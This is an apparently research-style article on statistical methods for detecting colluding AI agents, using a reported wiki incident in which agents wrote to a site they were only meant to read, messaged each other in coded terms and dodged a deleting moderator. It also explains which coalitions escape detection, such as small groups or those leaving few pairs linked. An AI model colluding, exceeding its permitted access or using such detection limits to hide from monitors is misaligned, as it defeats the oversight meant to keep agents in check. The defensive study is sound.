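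The quadratic assignment procedure renumbers the agents in one of the tables, moving each agent's whole row and column together. Every agent still has one partner, so only 15 arrangements are possible, and the p-value is 1/15. Renumbering changes which agent is which but preserves everything else about the table, including how many partners each agent has and whether those partners are linked to each other. The procedure can therefore test whether two relations, such as timing and mentions, are associated, but not whether one table contains too many links, because renumbering doesn't change the total.

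### The wiki incident

The German wiki's log is the largest public one on which anyone has tried such a test. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published it with its report on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026. The agents were working through timed series of questions, usually five per series, that required looking up facts on the web. In one series they had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question. After a break of 43 minutes 30 seconds, the follow-up questions came with very short deadlines. An agent that had reached the fourth question could help one still on the second by posting the questions it had been asked and its answers.

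The agents were meant to read the internet but not write to it, but as Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, the wiki's old software accepts edits through the kind of web request that normally only fetches a page. The agents' first successful edits, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and began deleting them. On 16 June the agents started to message each other explicitly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June one of them noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The investigators think OpenAI probably intervened.

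The log covers only part of what these agents did. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* that researchers had found activity on at least 12 more websites, some of it before or after the period the first report covered. The log also lacks many attempted edits. Lütje (2026) finds in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* that 59 per cent of the agents' attempts to save a page left no archived version.

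A name in this log is not necessarily a separate agent. The log has 3,103 names, but Lütje estimates that they belonged to about 876 runs of the task (plausible range 800 to 1,400). The estimate uses the fictitious date given to each run, which many agents put in their names. If runs draw dates at random from a 365-day year, the number of different dates indicates how many runs there were. Network addresses could not have linked the names, because the 14,591 archived edits came from 14,277 addresses. Any count of "different agents" on this wiki is therefore a count of different names, and one agent using two names would look like a pair.

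### A p-value produced by the analysis

Murtuza tested whether the agents edited the same pages close together in time. The first attempt gave a p-value of 0.0005 for coordination, but that result was an artefact.

Suppose the log contains ten pairs of edits within the window, six from different agents and four from the same agent. A correct test compares the six with the number of cross-agent pairs among the same ten after shuffling the agent names. Murtuza's first program had already discarded the same-agent pairs, as an analyst might when drawing a network of links between different agents. This leaves six pairs, all of them cross-agent under the real names, so no shuffle can produce a higher count. With thousands of pairs, a shuffle will almost always assign the same name to both edits in at least one pair and produce a lower count, which makes the real log look extreme regardless of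 what the agents did.

Murtuza found the error because all 2,286,667 candidate pairs in the actual data were cross-agent. The fix is to choose candidate pairs without looking at the names, then compare the names in the same way for the real log and every shuffle.

The p-value itself could have raised suspicion. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, which occurs whenever no shuffle reaches the real count. A two-sided test, which looks for counts that are either too high or too low, doubles the smaller tail, so its minimum is 2/2,001, or about 0.001. The corrected test gave exactly this minimum at every setting, which shows that no shuffle was as extreme as the log but not how far the log was from the shuffles.

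### What the corrected test found

For the main version of the corrected test, Murtuza used a 24-hour window, left out eight general pages, and kept only names with at least five edits. This left 606 names and 6,467 edits. Of 27,162 candidate pairs, 24,052 (88.55 per cent) joined two different names. That was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, so edits by the same agent clustered more than they would by chance. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building long lists of links in editing sessions.

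A one-sided test for coordination would have missed this clustering, but the two-sided test was almost certain to find it. If the 606 names were about equally active, two edits picked at random would have the same name about 0.15 per cent of the time, and shuffled data would contain about 41 same-name pairs. The log contained 3,110. The agents would have looked coordinated only if each had almost never edited the same page twice within a day.

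The test has little power because there are so many agents. In shuffled data, about 99.85 per cent of pairs are already cross-agent, leaving at most about 0.15 percentage points for collusion to add. Even 10,000 additional cross-agent pairs would have raised the observed share only from 88.55 to 91.6 per cent, still far below the shuffled share. Murtuza also warns that with 606 names of nearly equal size, the test has limited power to tell moderate coordination from chance.

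Murtuza repeated the test with other minimum numbers of edits and got the same direction each time:

| Minimum edits per name | Candidate pairs | Cross-agent | Same-agent pairs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% | 3,480 |
| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% | 3,410 |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% | 3,110 |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% | 1,980 |

Murtuza attributes the falling cross-agent share to prolific agents returning more often to their own pages. But part of the fall is arithmetic, because names with a single edit can appear only in cross-agent pairs, so removing them must lower the share. Between the first and third rows, same-agent pairs drop by about a tenth and cross-agent pairs by more than half. The four rows also reuse much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate logs would be.

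The 24-hour window is also a problem. De Marzo and colleagues found that the median page received all its edits within about an hour, so for most pages the window covered every edit, and the test measured which agents shared a page much more than which acted in step. Shuffling names only within each page would account for agents staying on their own pages, but it doesn't help with such a long window. When every pair of edits to a page counts, shuffling the names doesn't change the number of pairs made by different agents.

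A shorter window would fix that but could miss slow exchanges. Lütje found that the first report of a question or answer appeared a median of 3.4 hours before a later group of agents reached the same point. But 71 per cent of edits to existing pages went to a page edited in the previous ten minutes. The wiki's list of recent changes could produce much of that bunching, since agents tend to pick pages near the top.

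Murtuza suggests the quadratic assignment procedure as an improvement. It would improve the test if applied to agents, with a second table to compare against, such as a record of who answered whose requests. Applying it to edits would change nothing, because shuffling names over a fixed set of edit pairs already amounts to renumbering the edits in one of two tables.

### Busy pages

When Murtuza put the eight general pages back, they supplied 95 per cent of all candidate pairs, although the analysis covered 2,655 pages. Leaving them out keeps them from dominating the test, but it also discards evidence, because the agents used the front page heavily and fought the moderator over it. Murtuza kept these pages in the analyses that do not count pairs.

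A null model that preserves degrees, such as the BiCM, can keep pages with many editors in the test. The welcome page had 2,327 edits by 342 names. In a table that records only whether each name edited a page, not how often, it gives 58,311 pairs of names a page in common. The expected number of such pairs under the BiCM is between 58,311 and 58,463, because the model keeps the page's average number of editors at 342. The page therefore adds almost nothing to any excess, while two agents editing the same page still counts as surprising if the page has few editors.

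The BiCM leaves out time. To account for it, a defender could use a ten-minute window and shuffle names only among edits to the same page on the same day. Each page would then have its own baseline, and agents that kept answering each other on the front page could still stand out. A defender could also divide the amount of collusion by the number of chances to collude. *More than Independent* (2026), which simulates a small version of the wiki with a quiz game, does this so that larger groups don't score higher merely because they have more chances.

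### Collusion in the text

Anyone reading the log can see the collusion. Murtuza flagged 4,320 edits (31.6 per cent of the total) as messages passed between agents, and collusion.wiki quotes many of them. The aggregate test missed the collusion because it treated lists of links the same as replies to requests, and the lists produced enough same-agent pairs to mask the replies.

Murtuza first searched the text for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 edits. A sample of posts showed that the agents used other terms, including "relay", "cohort" and labels like R3 for the third question. Searching for those terms gave the figure of 4,320. In a check of 132 flagged edits, all contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This makes large errors unlikely, but it doesn't show that another agent read or used each message.

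The messages also show some sign of the timing pattern that the aggregate test was meant to find. For 73 per cent of them, the previous edit to the same page was made within the preceding day under a different name. The figure for all other edits, calculated from Murtuza's totals, is about 57 per cent. A few busy pages may account for some of the difference. Still, a test restricted to requests and the answers that follow them would probably have more power than one that counts every edit.

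Lütje ran a permutation test that did detect the change in behaviour. The test found the moment when the mix of topics in the posts changed most sharply, and compared that change with what would be expected by chance. It placed the break just before 9:30 on 16 June, with a p-value of 0.002. The first post about coordination had appeared at 9:27. Only seven of the 1,305 text additions before the break dealt with coordination, but by the next hour more than 80 per cent did. The test dates a change in the population but does not identify any pair of agents.

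Mistakes in the analysis also hid several other behaviours from Murtuza's early results. The first program gave each edit only one label, based on the first rule that fitted. Most edits got the broad label for coordination, so four rarer behaviours had a count of zero. The program also failed to match any of the moderator's 5,217 deletions to the edits, because page names differed between two files. After Murtuza fixed this, 3,969 matched. The log's own records then showed 62 edits, made under 53 names, that restored something the moderator had deleted.

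Murtuza also concludes that deletion suppressed activity, because pages received about 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). But most pages were active for only an hour or so, so edits would have fallen anyway. A fair comparison would use pages of the same age that the moderator had not yet deleted.

It is less clear how much the agents gained. Among the 510 groups of names whose progress Lütje could follow, coordination was not robustly associated with getting further through the questions. The agents' scores are not public, so Lütje measured progress by what the agents posted. The messages may therefore have improved answers in ways the log doesn't show.

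No one can measure a false-positive rate on this wiki because it has almost no innocent users. Before the agents arrived, people had edited it 20 times in a decade. De Marzo and colleagues separate the 1,201 names that wrote on pages about the timed questions from the rest, which mostly posted links. A defender could compare these two groups, but both come from the same operator's agents.

### Mutual information

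Counting edits within a window is suited to agents that act together. If one agent stops whenever another starts, the count falls, and a test that looks only for high counts will miss it. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence between two variables. For variables *X* and *Y*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) ln [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. This is the relative entropy between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent, so it is zero only when they are.

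Suppose two agents are each active in half of all hours. If they are independent, each combination of active and inactive has a probability of 0.25, and the mutual information is zero. If they match in 80 per cent of hours, the mutual information is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or 0.193 nats. It is the same if they differ in 80 per cent of hours. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which occurs when knowing whether one agent is active is enough to know whether the other is.

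Time-delayed mutual information compares what one agent does now with what another does some steps later. If A is active at random and B always copies A's activity an hour later, their mutual information is zero within the same hour and 0.693 at a delay of one hour. The delay shows the order of events but doesn't establish that one agent influenced the other. For example, two agents that both work by day and stop at night will have positive mutual information at many delays even if they never have any contact.

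Some dependence appears only in groups of three or more agents. Suppose agents A and B each toss a coin to decide whether to edit, and C edits an hour later if and only if exactly one of them did. Neither A's nor B's activity alone helps to predict C's, but together they determine it. Information that several variables provide only jointly is called synergy. A defender who tests every pair of agents in this example will find no dependence.

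### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used these ideas to test whether groups of AI agents behave as more than a collection of individuals. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group.

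In a later summary, Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If every agent guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if every agent guesses 6, it is 60. Agents that all follow the same strategy will keep jumping between these two totals, so some have to guess differently from the others. In the plain condition, agents received only instructions for the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona, a description of a fictional person to play. In the third, agents received personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Each condition had 200 groups.

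Riedl converted each guess to its deviation from an equal share of the target, then sorted the deviations into high and low. One measure calculated how much two agents' current guesses jointly revealed about their next guesses beyond what either revealed alone. Another used the group's total error, *V*:

*I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(agent's guess now; *V* next), summed over the ten agents.

A positive value means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain. If several agents carry the same information, the sum of their contributions counts it several times, so the measure can be negative even when synergy exists. A third measure was how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error.

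The pairwise and three-agent measures gave conflicting results about which groups were coordinated. The pairwise measure was significant at the 5 per cent level in 37 per cent of plain groups, 44 per cent of persona groups, and only 18 per cent of the groups told to think about the others. The three-agent measure was near zero in the plain and persona groups (p = 0.97 and 0.85) and clearly positive in the groups told to think about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). The conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups hit the target.

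For the measure based on the group's error, about 3.5 per cent of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Riedl combined the p-values of all 600 groups with Fisher's method, which pools evidence from independent tests, and got a value below 10⁻¹⁶. Pooling can show that a population of groups departs from a null model, but a defender who wants to know which group to investigate needs the individual results, and here they were no better than chance.

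The meaning of a significant result again depends on how the data are shuffled. The appendix describes reordering short blocks of rounds for all ten agents together, which keeps the guesses in each round together but breaks their connection to later rounds. Agents that responded separately to the same "too high" would then also produce a significant result. Riedl therefore added a stricter baseline, built from simulated agents that follow the feedback mechanically and ignore each other. In an analysis with three levels of guess instead of two, only the groups told to think about the others differed significantly from this baseline (p = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, the same analysis produced the opposite pattern. Those groups were not significant (p = 0.99), while the other two conditions were.

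These agents were also meant to coordinate, and were told in the third prompt to complement each other. The experiment therefore tests for coordination and doesn't show how collusion would differ.

### How much data these tests need

Mutual information estimated from a short log is too high on average, because chance differences between counts look like dependence. For variables with *r* and *c* possible values and *N* observations, the excess is roughly (*r* − 1)(*c* − 1)/(2*N*) nats. Three agents that each guess at one of two levels have eight joint states, and the group error has two possible values. Ten rounds give nine round-to-round transitions, so the excess is about 0.4 nats, more than half the maximum of 0.693. With 1,000 transitions, it would be about 0.0035 nats.

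Riedl used corrected estimates and compared them with shuffled data, which have a similar surplus, but these corrections can't make up for the missing evidence. When Riedl used only the first ten rounds, the measure based on the group's error was significant in only one of the three conditions (p = 0.028). About 23 per cent of the groups had hit the target and stopped before round ten.

For two agents that are each active half the time, standard theory gives the number of observations at which a test detects the dependence about half the time:

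| Share of hours in which they match | Mutual information (nats) | One pair, 1% cut-off | All pairs of 1,000 agents, Bonferroni at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.193 | 17 | 82 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 165 | 780 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 660 | 3,100 |

These figures assume that successive hours are independent. Testing agents that work in sessions takes more data, since ten active hours in a row are closer to one observation than to ten. Trading agents that bid every minute for weeks would supply enough data, but the agents on the German wiki would not, because 43 per cent of the names were used for only one edit. For such short-lived agents, a defender would have to pool runs that share a task or a role, and would learn about the group instead of the individual agents.

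In *Critical Mass*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins extends time-delayed measures of synergy to separate harmless coordination from collusion, and tests the approach in simulations. Success in simulations would not guarantee success on a live platform. A writer and a permitted fact-checker can have the same timing and synergy as two colluding agents, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a record of how permitted teams behave on the same task.

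Jenkins also derives thresholds for the number of agents, network density and communication bandwidth, above which collusion sustains itself. If such thresholds exist on real platforms, a defender could watch most closely when a population approaches one. *More than Independent* found that a measurement between two copies of a model predicted the collusion rate in groups of up to 16, so a sudden jump in collusion seems unlikely in groups that small. The German wiki had up to 340 names active at the same time, far more than 16.

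## Finding a colluding group and the smallest one detectable

Suppose ten agents collude on the wiki with 10,000 equally popular pages, and each pair of them shares three pages on average. A Bonferroni correction over all pairs requires seven shared pages, so the pairwise test would flag only one or two of their 45 pairs. A cut-off of three pages links about 26 of the 45 pairs, but also links about 1,080 innocent pairs.

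A single link is then weak evidence of collusion, but an unusual number of links within one group is much stronger evidence. Ten agents picked at random have on average 0.1 links among themselves, and the ring has 26. The defender doesn't know which ten agents to look at, and there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. Searching them all can still work because, as the group gets larger, the evidence grows faster than the correction for searching. Going from ten agents to twenty multiplies the number of pairs by 4.2, but the logarithm of the number of possible groups by only 1.8.

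### Community detection

The usual way to look for groups is to run a community detection algorithm on the validated network. These algorithms divide the agents into groups so that most links connect agents in the same group. Many maximise modularity, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if every agent kept the same number of links but had random partners.

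An algorithm that picks the best of a vast number of divisions will find groups in noise too. A random network of 1,000 agents in which 1 per cent of pairs have a link contains about 166 triangles. Denser random networks contain larger groups. Le, Pavan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* that if half of all pairs have a link, the largest clique (a group in which every pair has a link) has about 2 log₂ *N* members in a large network of *N* agents. For 1,000 agents the formula gives 20, but a direct count of the expected cliques gives a largest size of about 15.

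The table of agents and pages has the same problem. If 1,000 agents each edit a random tenth of 1,000 pages, there will be on average about seven cases where five agents all edited the same five pages.

*Community Detection in Random Networks* (Arias-Castro and Verzelen, 2013) notes that a defender can use modularity as a test by setting a threshold, but needs a null model to set it. On the wiki, the defender could draw many tables from the BiCM, run the pairwise test and the community algorithm on each, and compare the highest modularity found with that of the real network. Shuffling the validated network's links would be quicker but less accurate, because innocent links cluster more than shuffled ones. When five innocent editors work on the same page, for example, all ten pairs among them gain a shared page.

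Maximizing modularity also hides small groups. Merging two groups raises modularity whenever the number of links between them exceeds *K*₁*K*₂/(2*L*), where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the groups' total degrees and *L* is the number of links in the network. For example, if two rings each contain five fully interlinked agents, and each agent also has ten chance links, each ring has a total degree of 70. In a network of 5,000 links the threshold is 0.49, so a single chance link between the rings is enough for the algorithm to merge them.

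### Testing three or more agents at once

The defender can also skip the links and test whole groups on the original table. Cells in the BiCM are independent, so the probability that every member of a group edited a given page is the product of their link probabilities. The rest of the test works as it does for pairs. On the wiki with equally popular pages, a Bonferroni correction at 1 per cent for each group size gives these requirements:

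| Agents in the group | Possible groups | Pages that all must share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 7 |
| 3 | 166 million | 4 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 3 |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 2 |

Five agents that all edited the same two pages are therefore stronger evidence of collusion than two agents with six pages in common. Shared edits are weaker evidence when the pages are popular. On the wiki with ten popular pages, all five agents would edit any given popular page by chance one time in 32, so the group would need ten shared pages to be detectable.

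Musciotto, Battiston and Mantegna (2021), in *Detecting informative higher-order interactions in statistically validated hypergraphs*, developed a group test that needs no fitted model. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two nodes, and the test validates these larger links, or hyperedges. It handles each group size separately, so for groups of three it uses only the pages with exactly three editors. If there are *N* such pages, and agents *i*, *j* and *k* edited *N*(*i*), *N*(*j*) and *N*(*k*) of them, the probability that all three share exactly *T* is

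*P*(*T*) = Σ *h*(*X*; *N*, *N*(*i*), *N*(*j*)) × *h*(*T*; *N*, *X*, *N*(*k*)), summed over *X*,

where *h*(*x*; *N*, *a*, *b*) is the hypergeometric probability that random sets of *a* and *b* pages have *x* in common. The first factor covers the pages that *i* and *j* share, and the second covers how many of those *k* edited too.

Suppose 30 agents each edited ten of 100 such pages, and three of the agents have the same four pages in common. No pair of them is significant on its own, because four shared pages have a p-value of 0.008 and the Bonferroni cut-off for 435 pairs is 0.000023. The p-value for all three together is 0.0000006, which is below the cut-off of 0.0000025 for all 4,060 possible trios. This understates the evidence because the formula allows a page to have any number of editors. It gives an expected 0.1 shared pages per trio, but 100 pages with three editors each average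 only 0.025 per trio.

Pairwise links can also suggest a group that never met. Musciotto and colleagues give the example of three researchers who have often written papers in pairs but never all together. In their data on contacts between pupils at a French high school, most of the larger groups that the pairwise method found had never all been together. In simulations where each group met exactly five times, the group test found every group and reported no false ones. The pairwise method missed more groups as agents joined more of them, because it merged groups that shared members. Random errors in the data made both methods less accurate, but the group test still did better.

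Validating a group statistically doesn't prove collusion, just as validating a pair doesn't. Musciotto and colleagues tested votes in 8,915 US Supreme Court cases and found that the groups of justices who voted together unusually often were also unusually similar in how liberal they were. Shared opinions would explain their voting together without any arrangement.

Because the test requires an exact group size, an outsider can distort its result. If a passer-by edits the page where five colluders meet, the page has six editors and no longer counts towards the group of five. *Identifying maximal sets of significantly interacting nodes in higher-order networks* (2022) offers a version for core groups that extra members occasionally join. The calculation also becomes difficult beyond about 15 agents. Some logs, such as those of private messages, record only pairs. For these, *Scalable detection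 of higher-order interactions in network data* (Zang, Zhang and Kirkley, 2026) presents a fast way to reconstruct the groups behind the pairs and a boundary for predicting which groups can be recovered.

### Scan statistics

A defender can search groups of every size for the most unusual one. The result is called a scan statistic. Mohsin and Rahman credit the idea to Kulldorff, who in 1997 searched for unusual regions on a map. They credit a fast version for large sets to Neill in 2012.

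Suppose some detector has already given each agent a suspicion score. For a possible coalition *C*, the formula that Mohsin and Rahman use on small committees of AI agents is

*S*(*C*) = (mean score in *C* − mean score of the others) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|others|),

where the vertical bars stand for the number of agents. The denominator allows for the fact that averages over few agents vary more. The scan statistic is the largest *S*(*C*), and the group that produces it is the list of suspects.

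Sorting the agents by score makes the search fast, because the best group of any given size consists of the top scorers. If a group contained an agent with a lower score than someone outside it, swapping the two would raise the group's mean and lower the mean of the remaining agents. This leaves one candidate per size. Suppose six agents have scores of 3.1, 2.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.5. The best groups of one to five agents have *S* values of 2.4, 3.4, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.6, so the suspects are the top two. The defender checks five groups instead of 62, and with 1,000 agents would check 999 instead of about 10³⁰¹.

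The formula needs a change before it can be used to identify suspects in a large population. If 1,000 honest agents have scores that follow a bell curve, the group with the highest *S* is roughly the upper half, at about 25. Twenty colluders would need to score nearly six standard deviations above everyone else to reach that. Comparing each group with honest groups of the same size avoids the problem.

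*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that no test is known to be the most powerful for every coalition size and signal strength.

Sorting stops working when the evidence is about pairs, because what an agent adds to a group then depends on who else is in it. If the defender wants the 20 agents with the most links among themselves, the 20 with the most links overall may be the wrong choice, since they may have few links to each other. Arias-Castro and Verzelen point out that a fast method for this search would also find the largest clique in any network. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it in a manageable time on every large network, and most computer scientists think none exists.

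A related search looks for the group with the most links per member, whatever its size. It is fast because it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows as a fixed power of the number of agents. But it is less useful, because Arias-Castro and Verzelen show that the group it finds is nearly the whole network unless the hidden group is very dense.

### Twenty colluders among a thousand agents

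In an example validated network of 1,000 agents, 1 per cent of pairs have a link by chance. Twenty of the agents collude, and half of the pairs among them have a link.

The simplest test counts all the links. Chance alone produces 4,995 on average, with a standard deviation of about 70. The colluders' 190 pairs add about 93 links, which raises the total by only 1.3 standard deviations. With a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the test would detect the coalition about 16 per cent of the time. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the defender knows the background rate exactly. A background rate of 1.02 per cent instead of 1 per cent would add about as many links as the colluders do.

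A full scan uses the locations of the links by counting them within every group of 20 agents. The 20 colluders have about 95 links among themselves, compared with about two for 20 innocent agents. The probability that a particular group of 20 innocent agents has 95 or more is below 10⁻¹³⁴. There are 3.4 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, so by the union bound (the rule behind the Bonferroni correction) the chance that any of them has so many links is at most the product of these two numbers, about 10⁻⁹³. A cut-off of 44 links keeps the false-positive rate well below 1 per cent, and the colluders' expected 95 links are more than seven standard deviations above it.

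The search for links per member fails here, however. The coalition has 4.75 links per agent, while the whole network has 5.09.

### The smallest group a scan can find

The same calculation for smaller coalitions, still with half their pairs linked, shows where the scan stops working:

| Colluders | Links needed for a 1% false-positive rate | Chance of catching them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 of 21 | 19% |
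| 8 | 15 of 28 | 43% |
| 9 | 17 of 36 | 69% |
| 10 | 19 of 45 | 88% |
| 12 | 24 of 66 | 99% |

The smallest coalition that the scan catches more than half the time has nine agents. A defender who doesn't know the coalition's size has to scan for several sizes. Scanning for every size from 2 to 50 lowers the chance of catching nine colluders from 69 to 57 per cent, so nine is still the smallest detectable size. Seven colluders would not stand out, because chance produces on average about six groups of seven agents with at least 11 links.

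A formula gives nearly the same answer. Write *n* for the size of the coalition, *N* for the number of agents, *p*₀ for the share of innocent pairs with a link and *p*₁ for the share of colluding pairs with one. The relative entropy between the two,

*H* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)),

measures the average evidence in each colluding pair. A particular group of *n* innocent agents looks as dense as the coalition with probability at most e^(−*Hn*(*n* − 1)/2), and there are at most (e*N*/*n*)^*n* groups. The product of the two is below 1 when

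(*n* − 1)*H* > 2(1 + ln(*N*/*n*)).

In the example, *H* is 1.61 nats. With eight colluders, the left side is 11.3 and the right side is 11.7, so the condition just fails. With nine, the left side is 12.9 and the right side is 11.4, so it holds.

For very large networks the condition simplifies to *nH* > 2 ln(*N*/*n*), and Arias-Castro and Verzelen prove that this limit applies to every test, however long it takes to run. If a coalition falls clearly below the limit and also adds too few links to shift the total number of links, no test does much better than guessing. The simplified condition would make seven the smallest detectable group size, because it drops terms that still matter with 1,000 agents. The theorem also assumes larger groups and more background links than the example has. *Community Detection in Sparse Random Networks* (Verzelen and Arias-Castro, 2013) covers networks with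 fewer links but does not fully determine the limit for them.

The size of the smallest detectable coalition depends heavily on how dense the links are. The next table gives the smallest coalition among 1,000 agents that each test detects at least half the time, with a 1 per cent false-positive rate and a known group size.

| Innocent pairs with a link | Scan, all colluding pairs linked | Scan, half linked | Scan, a quarter linked | Counting all links, half linked |
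|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 6 | 11 | 15 |
| 1% | 5 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 | 14 | 39 | 41 |
| 10% | 7 | 21 | 77 | 51 |

Colluders can hide a much larger coalition if they leave links between fewer of their pairs, especially in a busy network. In the bottom row, the smallest detectable coalition grows from 7 agents to 77 when only a quarter of the pairs are linked instead of all of them.

The defender influences both densities by choosing the cut-off for linking a pair. In the ring whose pairs share three pages on average, a cut-off of two pages links 80 per cent of colluding pairs and 2.6 per cent of innocent ones, which gives an *H* of 2.4 nats. *H* rises to 2.9 nats at a cut-off of three pages and falls to 2.5 at four. The seven-page cut-off that Bonferroni requires is right for accusing pairs, but it gives an *H* of only 0.5 nats and so loses most of the evidence about the group.

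All these figures assume that innocent links arise independently, and in a validated network they don't. If they did, then on the wiki with equally popular pages and a cut-off of three shared pages, the probability that all ten pairs among five innocent agents are linked would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. But the five agents can also meet on the same three pages, which links every pair at once. The probability of that is about 5 × 10⁻²⁴, more than 2,000 times higher, though still negligible after multiplying by the 8.3 trillion groups of five. The difference could matter on a wiki with popular pages or shared tasks, so the defender should set the cut-off by running the whole scan on tables drawn from the null model.

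### What fast tests can find

Nobody can check 3.4 × 10⁴¹ groups one by one, so a practical defender needs a shortcut. Counting triangles, one of Verzelen and Arias-Castro's tests for sparse networks, works well in the example. Chance produces about 166 triangles, with a standard deviation of about 15. The 20 colluders barely change the number of links, but they raise the number of triangles to about 318, ten standard deviations above the chance level. With this test, the smallest coalition that a defender would catch at least half the time has about 13 agents, compared with nine for the full scan.

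Counting triangles shows that a group exists but not which agents are in it. To find them, the defender could start with the agents that have at least 19 links, which would be about 11 of the colluders and seven innocent agents. Within this set, the colluders have many links to each other, while the innocent agents have almost none. Arias-Castro and Verzelen also analyse a fast approximation to the scan. Their condition for it requires a value above 2, and the example gives 5.8.

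In larger populations, fast tests need a larger colluding group than the full scan does. Researchers usually study this gap through the planted clique problem, in which half of all pairs have a link by chance and someone adds every missing link within a hidden group. An exhaustive search finds the group once it has more than about 2 log₂ *N* members. Every known polynomial-time method needs a group of at least some fixed multiple of √*N* members, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026). Before that paper, the best method that runs in close to the time it takes to read the network needed about 0.61√*N* members.

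With 1,000 agents the two limits are nearly equal, at about 20 and 19. With a million they are 40 and 607. Kunisky and Mao lower the second limit to 332 with an algorithm about as slow as multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns each. Their methods can find smaller groups, but the number of steps rises steeply. Finding a group of 76 among a million agents would take on the order of 10²⁵ steps.

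Hajek, Wu and Xu (2014), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs*, extend this to hidden groups that are denser than the background by a constant factor. They write the background link rate as *N*^−α and the group's size as *N*^β, and find three regimes:

- If β > 1/2 + α/4, counting all the links is enough.
- If β lies between α and 1/2 + α/4, the full scan works, but no polynomial-time test does.
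- If β is smaller than both, no test works.

Suppose α is 0.4 and there are a million agents, so that about 0.4 per cent of pairs are linked. Ignoring constant factors, the scan could then find groups as small as about 250 agents, while fast tests would need groups of about 4,000. Once α exceeds 2/3, the second regime disappears and counting links is as good as any test. The results show only how the limits grow with *N*, and are too coarse for a case such as 20 colluders among 1,000 agents.

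The gap is similar if the defender has a score for each pair of agents instead of a link. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) considers a hidden group of *k* agents. If the group is much smaller than the square root of the population, the full scan needs a signal in each pair well above 1/√*k* (which is 0.22 for 20 colluders), while fast tests need a signal of about 1 or more.

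These barriers are unproven. Hajek and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can solve the planted clique problem. The evidence is decades of failed attempts to find one and proofs that certain families of algorithms cannot solve it. Such assumptions can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a different assumption on which many hardness results rested. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those results survive in a slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis from 1990. One of the surviving results concerns how hard it is even to approximate the densest group of a given size.

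## Telling collusion from common causes and imitation

A scan that finds nine closely linked agents may have found nine copies of one model, or one agent and eight imitators. Agents in either group can act alike without colluding, but both groups violate the BiCM's assumption that agents' choices are independent after adjusting for each agent's activity and each page's popularity.

### Models that make the same mistakes

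Models that answer test questions separately have no chance to copy each other, so any excess agreement between them must have a common cause. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two public collections, one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 per cent on HELM, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random.

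On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. A defender therefore can't assume two agents are independent just because their models have different names.

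Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

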